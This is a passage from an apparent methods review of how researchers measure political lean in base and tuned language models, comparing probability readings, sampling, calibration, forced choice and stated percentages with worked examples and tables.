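The lean in a base model's policy proposals may come from the type of document it is continuing rather than from the model as a whole. A reader of the European summary pointed out that documents that open with policy recommendations, such as white papers from campaign groups and academic reports, come mostly from people who want governments to do more. A base model that continues such an opening will write what those authors usually write, so its proposals may lean left even if it would continue a radio phone-in or a small-business forum quite differently. This objection is weaker for comments on parties and public figures, where the prompt doesn't point so clearly to one type of author.

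Rozado suspects that the base models' mild lean comes from Wikipedia, journalism and academic writing, but doubts that these make up enough of the training text to explain it. In the political part of OLMo 2's corpora, blogs were the most prominent source, and they supplied a larger share of the right-leaning documents than of the left-leaning ones. Well-known news outlets supplied more of the left-leaning documents. This gives some support to his suspicion about journalism, although most of the political text comes from elsewhere.

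### Whether the lean comes only from tuning

These results conflict with Aldahoul and colleagues' stronger claim, that the partisan pattern comes from tuning alone, but fit their weaker claim, that tuning may only amplify it. In OLMo 2's tuning data, 97% of the documents that took a side on environmental protection supported it, compared with 80% in its main corpus, so tuning on such data could well strengthen an existing lean. A correlation can't measure by how much, because it would stay the same if every stance doubled in strength.

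Part of the conflict comes from the scales' different zero points. For Ceron and colleagues, zero means equal support for and opposition to a policy. On the CES, zero is the position of the average American respondent, who is evidently somewhat liberal on these items. The base version of Falcon 3 scored slightly right of zero on the CES, yet 24 of its 41 answers were liberal. Judging by the three base models' answers and scores, zero corresponds to roughly 60% liberal answers. A model that leans mildly left could therefore score as an exact centrist on the CES and as mildly left-wing on the European statements.

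The remaining difference is harder to attribute to the base models' weak stances. Aldahoul and colleagues counted only each model's most frequent answer to each item, which magnifies a weak lean. With enough runs, a model that chose the liberal option 55% of the time on every item would be counted as liberal on all of them. Qwen's base version instead gave 24 liberal and 21 conservative answers. Either its lean varied from item to item, or something other than political content, such as a preference for the word "Support", decided many of its answers.

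One study also used European voting-advice statements and the other American policy proposals, which cover different disputes and may differ in the proportion of items on which agreement is left-wing. No base model appears in both studies. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest in the CES comparison, already leaned left before tuning, as OLMo and Falcon 2 did on the European statements. OLMo may be a less pure base model, since OLMo 2's pretraining text included FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions. That can't explain Falcon 2's correlation, which was nearly as high as OLMo's, because its listed training data do not include FLAN.

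Testing each group of models on the other group's questionnaire would separate these explanations. If OLMo's base version scored near zero on the CES items, the difference would come from the questions and the scoring. It would come from the models if the base versions of Qwen and Falcon 3 showed no left-wing pattern on the 239 European statements.

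## The same model read by probabilities, by sampling and by forced choice

An invented example shows how much readings of the same model can differ. After a question about a new tax, a base model gives "Support" a next-token probability of 0.012, "Oppose" 0.008, and all other tokens together 0.98. Assume for now that every other token begins a continuation that doesn't answer the question.

Rescaling the two permitted answers gives 0.012 / 0.020, or 60% support. A researcher who records only the likelier permitted answer gets 100% support. Another researcher samples up to ten replies and picks an answer at random if none is valid, as Rozado's script did on some tests. All ten tries fail with a probability of 0.98^10, or 82%, so the expected reading is

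0.18 × 60% + 0.82 × 50% = 52% support

| Reading | Support | Score from −1 (always oppose) to +1 (always support) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rescaled probabilities | 60% | +0.20 |
| Likelier permitted answer | 100% | +1.00 |
| Ten tries, then a random pick | 52% | +0.04 |

If every item on a test looked like this and "Support" were always the right-wing answer, the same model would score as mildly right-wing, as far right as the scale goes, or centrist, depending on the method. At a temperature of zero, the model would probably never write "Support" or "Oppose", so the script would pick every answer at random.

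Discarding the invalid replies would give 60% on average, but a reliable estimate would need a great many samples. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) drew 500 samples per question from each of their models and treated unmatched replies as a human survey treats non-response. For the invented item, 500 samples would contain about ten valid answers, and the share of support among them would have a standard error of about 15 points.

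### Answer words before any question

Some of the other 98% may go to answers in different words, such as "No" or "Against". *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how strings that mean the same thing, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for a fixed amount of probability. The string on the researcher's list therefore gets less probability than all the wordings of that answer combined.

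Suppose other ways of expressing support have a total probability of 0.013 in the invented item, and other ways of expressing opposition have 0.037. Support then totals 0.025 and opposition 0.045, which makes support 36% instead of the rescaled 60%. The rescaled reading wrongly showed majority support because it left out these other wordings, which were more likely to express opposition.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this competition can't change the winning answer if the total probability of everything outside the list is smaller than the gap between the two most likely answers on it. The invented item doesn't meet this condition, because the gap is 0.004 and the outside probability is 0.98. The Qwen base model that Bladon and Bent tested put 99.8% of its probability on its two answer letters, so it meets the condition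 whenever the letters' probabilities differ by more than 0.2 percentage points.

Even then, the condition guarantees only which answer wins, not the exact share. If all the probability outside the two answers could belong to either one, the share of support lies between P(Support) and 1 − P(Oppose). For probabilities of 0.56 and 0.40, that range is 56% to 60%. For the invented item it is 1.2% to 99.2%, so we learn almost nothing from the reading of 60%. Letters have fewer synonyms than words, but using them introduces the preference for "A" seen in the census experiments.

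Answer words also differ in how common they are. A model may be more likely to write "Support" than "Oppose" after almost any text, even a form with no question on it. Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by reweighting each option according to how likely it is in that kind of task before the specific question is considered. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) similarly runs the prompt with its content left blank and uses the result to adjust the real reading.

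If the empty prompt gives "Support" 0.006 and "Oppose" 0.002, the question doubles the probability of "Support" (0.012 / 0.006) and quadruples that of "Oppose" (0.008 / 0.002). Rescaling these ratios to sum to 1 gives 2 / (2 + 4), or 33% support.

The correction works well on tasks with right answers. In *Calibrate Before Use*, the largest GPT-3, a base model, sorted news stories by topic. With no worked examples, the correction raised its accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9%. With four examples, accuracy rose from 61.0% to 85.9%, and the standard deviation of accuracy across different sets of examples fell from 10.9 points to 1.3.

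On political items, calibration could remove agreement bias, which remains when the options are shuffled. A model that favours the word "agree" will also favour it in the empty prompt, which leaves out the statement, so calibration cancels the preference. But if the statement doesn't change the model's probabilities, the calibrated reading is exactly 50%. The choice of empty prompt also matters, particularly for a base model, because a blank form and a form with a question on it may be different kinds of document.

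### First tokens and written answers

Most experiments that compare different readings of the same model have used instruction-tuned models. *My Answer is C* tested six of them on 414 Pew questions about public issues, asking each question ten times with the options in a different order each time. It recorded the option letter with the highest first-token probability, then let the model write its reply and used a trained classifier to identify the option the model chose. The classifier was 99% accurate on hand-labelled replies.

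The first-token probabilities and the written answers often disagreed. The mismatch rate fell from 66.2% for the smallest Llama 2 chat model (7 billion parameters) to 13.3% for the largest (70 billion). Refusals explain much of the mismatch, since the smallest model refused up to 51.4% of the questions in writing while its first-token probabilities still yielded a letter. Other replies began with a word such as "Sure" instead of an answer letter. On exam questions, the smallest model's written answers were right 41.0% of the time and its first-token answers 34.9%, so the written answers also measured its knowledge better.

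The written answers were more consistent across the ten orders in five of the six models. Refusals may explain part of this consistency, because a model that refuses a question in all ten orders counts as perfectly consistent. *Look at the Text* (2024), a follow-up, found that written answers also held up better under other changes to the prompt. Mistral was the exception. Its first tokens matched its written answers, and both readings were about equally robust.

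A worked example in the prompt could badly distort the first-token reading. When the example ended with "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 chat model's first token favoured C on about 85% of the questions, compared with 32.1% when the prompt asked it to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly. Replacing the "C" with "A/B/C" moved both readings towards A and B. Santurkar and colleagues had used the same template, so copying from the sample answer may partly explain why adding the example changed davinci's score so much.

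Base models have little reason to refuse or to begin with "Sure", but their first token can still be misleading because, as Weeber and colleagues found, they tend to list several of the options. If a model continues a question by copying out "Support, Oppose, Not sure", its first token is "Support", so a probability reading counts it as support even though the full text takes no side. If "Oppose" came first in the list, the same habit would be counted as opposition.

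Letting a base model write more doesn't necessarily solve this, because a classifier that is 99% accurate on chat models' replies may do much worse on a base model's, as Rozado's did. A useful check would be to count how often the first token and the finished text favour the same option, with human raters judging a sample of the texts.

### Forced and open answers

Röttger and colleagues found that ten of the twelve earlier studies using the Political Compass Test had prompted models to pick exactly one option. They tried four such prompts, ranging from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. One Mistral model always gave a valid answer with all four prompts. The two GPT-4 models almost never did, and the Llama 2 models complied with the plain instructions but stopped when the prompt added threats.

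The researchers also read 100 of the invalid replies that models gave when they were not forced to choose. The model argued for both sides in 63% of them and for one side in 22%, and it refused to answer in only 6%. Forced choice therefore often turned a two-sided reply into a one-sided one. A base model's invalid replies are often unrelated to the options, so forcing a choice may turn unrelated text into a political opinion.

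For the open setting, Röttger and colleagues removed the options and asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral to write texts such as a blog post or an opinion piece. They still told the models to take a clear stance, so both settings forced them to take a position. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched the other way on any statement.

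Röttger and colleagues describe the result as a shift to the right and towards libertarian answers. By their percentages, GPT-3.5 moved right on 4 of 6 economic statements and Mistral on 7 of 10. GPT-3.5 also moved in the libertarian direction on 11 of 13 social statements, and Mistral on 9 of 13. But a change in how readily the models agree could produce nearly the same figures.

The wording of the test makes this plausible. *Navigating the digital spectrum* reconstructed the test's scoring and found that agreement is left-wing on half of the 18 economic statements and right-wing on the other half. The 43 social statements split 31 to 12. If agreement is the authoritarian answer on the 31, a model that only became more likely to disagree would move in the libertarian direction on about 9 of 13 social statements and to the right on about half the economic ones. The observed counts are close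 to this, so they are weak evidence that the open format brought out different political views.

Röttger and colleagues argue that developers train an instruction-tuned model towards particular preferences, so it at least has default positions that an evaluation can try to find. They cite a warning against treating a base model as one human-like persona. Removing the forced choice from a base model's prompt therefore only gives the model a different document to continue.

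### Probabilities and stated distributions

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared probability readings with two kinds of written output. The model either writes thirty answers in a row ("ABBBA...") or states the percentages directly, for example 25% for A and 20% for B.

The first test used a biased coin. The prompt stated how often the coin landed heads and asked the model to simulate a flip, so the probability of "H" should have matched that rate. It was often far off, but the models came much closer when they generated a sequence of thirty flips or stated the percentage. The prompt contained the correct answer, so the mismatch was between what the models could report and how they sampled.

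They then asked the models to reproduce the opinions of groups such as Democrats. The table gives the average total variation distance from the groups' real answers, where 0 is a perfect match. It covers questions from Pew, international surveys and a survey about interest in books.

| Model | Probabilities | Probabilities after temperature scaling | Thirty answers in a row | Stated percentages |
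| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.273 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.455 | 0.296 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.495 | 0.469 | 0.328 | 0.244 |

Giving every option the same share would have produced an error of 0.363, lower than any of the raw probability readings. Temperature scaling, which here makes a distribution less concentrated, halved GPT-4's error. Most of that error therefore came from putting too much probability on one answer. Scaling barely helped Llama 3, whose probabilities must have been wrong in other ways too. The sequences are also limited, because even thirty perfect draws from the real distribution would have an average error of 0.115.

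A base model that spread its answers evenly would therefore score better than GPT-4's raw probabilities, even if it had no information about the groups. An even spread similarly does well on the Pew alignment score.

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025), a study based on the World Values Survey, uses the percentages a model states rather than its probabilities, citing Meister and colleagues' results. Stated percentages suit a study of how well models match national opinion, but they are a poor way to find a model's own political leaning, because a model that estimates 48% public support for a tax might still argue for the tax in nine out of ten essays.

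A base model could produce such percentages by continuing a table of poll results, but a percentage near the centre would then describe the public covered by the table. The method is also demanding. Meister and colleagues left smaller models out of their comparison because those models struggled to write the thirty-answer sequences, and a base model has not been trained to follow such instructions.

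A model that states similar percentages each time it is asked may still be wrong. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, had nine open-weight models state how likely travellers were to choose each of 300 airports, and ran similar tests on restaurants and products. Each model's top choices settled quickly over repeated runs. But the answers of Llama models of different sizes differed by 0.36 to 0.50 on Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure that is zero for identical distributions. Changing the prompt shifted a model's answers by only 0.13 to 0.33. The models can't all be right about the same travellers, even though each one's top choices were stable.

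### Four arrangements of the Political Compass

*Navigating the digital spectrum* uses probabilities to read eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. All eight are instruction-tuned, although the paper labels its results without a persona "base". The study is still useful for interpreting base models because it calculates the score a model would get if it ignored the statements.

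They rescaled the probabilities of the four answer keys, such as A to D, and tested each set of options in four arrangements: the usual one, with the answer texts reversed, with the keys reversed, and with both reversed. The table shows the results that three fixed habits would produce.

| Habit | Usual arrangement | Texts reversed | Keys reversed | Both reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
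| Always key A | strongly disagree | strongly agree | strongly agree | strongly disagree |
| Always the first option | strongly disagree | strongly agree | strongly disagree | strongly agree |
| Always "strongly disagree" | strongly disagree | strongly disagree | strongly disagree | strongly disagree |

After averaging, a preference for a key or a position gives a score at the exact centre of the compass, as do answers chosen at random. Agreement bias still gives an off-centre score, because the test's social statements do not balance agreement and disagreement. A score away from zero could therefore come from agreement bias, but not from a preference for a key or a position alone.

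The researchers calculate that, without the averaging, always choosing the first option gives 0.0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, which they call an authoritarian bias. The size of the social score fits the 31-to-12 imbalance. A social statement moves the score by an average of 0.47 between its extreme answers, so 19 unbalanced statements at half that value add up to about 4.5. The direction is harder to accept, since Röttger and colleagues found that moving from agreement to disagreement mostly shifted the result in a libertarian direction.

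The probability reading also makes a content-blind model look precise. The researchers calculated the expected score from the probabilities instead of drawing answers, so a model that divides its probability evenly scores zero every time. If its answers were drawn at random, its scores would vary from test to test, with a standard deviation of about 2.0 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social one.

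The smallest Gemma scored near the centre, so the researchers looked at its individual answers. For each statement, they checked whether the most likely answer pointed in the left-wing or libertarian direction, giving the two kinds of social statement equal weight. A model whose answers did not depend on the statements would get 50%. The table covers prompts without a persona.

| Model | Left-wing answers, economic | Libertarian answers, social | "Strongly" answers, economic / social |
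| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 50% | 79% / 78% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56% | 57% | 61% / 62% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 70% | 61% / 57% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 55% | 55% | 58% / 60% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 67% | 69% | 67% / 66% |

The smallest Gemma picked "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" nearly four times out of five, but the directions of those answers cancelled out. A preference for the first or last key would produce this pattern. By contrast, when the prompt told the 27-billion-parameter Gemma to be a centrist, its share of "strongly" answers fell to 21% on economic statements and 26% on social ones, while the direction of its answers changed little.

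A respondent with firm left-wing views on half the statements and firm right-wing views on the rest would also score 50%. The personas help to rule this out, because the smallest Gemma stayed at 50% on both axes under all five, including those from opposite corners of the compass. The 12-billion-parameter version moved from −2.73 on the economic axis to +6.94 with a free-market persona and −7.42 with a Marxist one. The researchers therefore read the smallest model's central score as a weak signal, and this evidence supports that reading well.

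In the four largest models tested, lowering the temperature reduced the spread of answers to a given prompt but made the scores depend more on the prompt's wording, and the total variation stayed roughly the same. At temperature zero, where only the likeliest answer is recorded, identical answers on repeated runs can therefore hide uncertainty that would appear if the prompt changed.

The scores also moved when the models wrote an answer before choosing a key. On matched English prompts, ordinary written answers shifted the scores 0.65 points to the left and 0.72 points in the libertarian direction, though the intervals that allow for differences between models include zero. With explicit reasoning, the shifts were 1.91 and 1.54 points. Only 12 prompts per model matched exactly, so these estimates are rough.

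The four arrangements and the check of individual answers would work on a base model without changes, since they need only next-token probabilities. The persona check would need a suitable document, such as the interview transcripts in which Grief-Albert and colleagues stated the participant's group. If the base model stayed at 50% whichever group the transcript named, there would be little reason to call its score centrist. If its answers changed to match the group, the prompt could at least bring out political content, and the researcher could then look for a lean in transcripts that name no group.

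### What each reading does with a non-answer

| Reading | What happens to a non-answer | Which way errors push the score | Check that exposes them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rescaled probabilities | Rescaling removes it | Towards the commoner word or letter; towards zero after averaging over orders | Report the total probability of the permitted answers; swap order and letters separately |
| Likelier permitted answer | The likelier option replaces it | Away from zero on a single item, in either direction; a fixed "agree" may cancel over a balanced test | Report the gap between the options; reverse the statement |
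| Probabilities calibrated on an empty prompt | Rescaling removes it | Towards zero if the model ignores the statement; either way if the empty prompt is unsuitable | Try several empty prompts; test items with known answers |
| Sampling with retries and a random pick | A random answer replaces it after the last try | Towards the score of random answers, usually near zero | Count first-try failures and random picks |
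| Sampling with invalid replies dropped | It leaves the sample | Towards the side whose replies are easier to recognise; few valid replies add noise either way | Report the valid share for each item; have people rate a sample of replies |
| Forced-choice prompt | It becomes a choice if the model complies | Towards whatever the wording favours, often agreement | Remove the instruction; ask the opposite question |
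| Open text with a stance classifier | The classifier marks it neutral or unrelated, or mistakes it for a stance | Towards zero if it counts as neutral; either way if the classifier is biased | Compare with human ratings of base-model text, separately for each stance |
| Stated percentages | The researcher discards or repairs it | Towards the model's estimate of public opinion | Compare with real surveys and with the side the model takes in open text |
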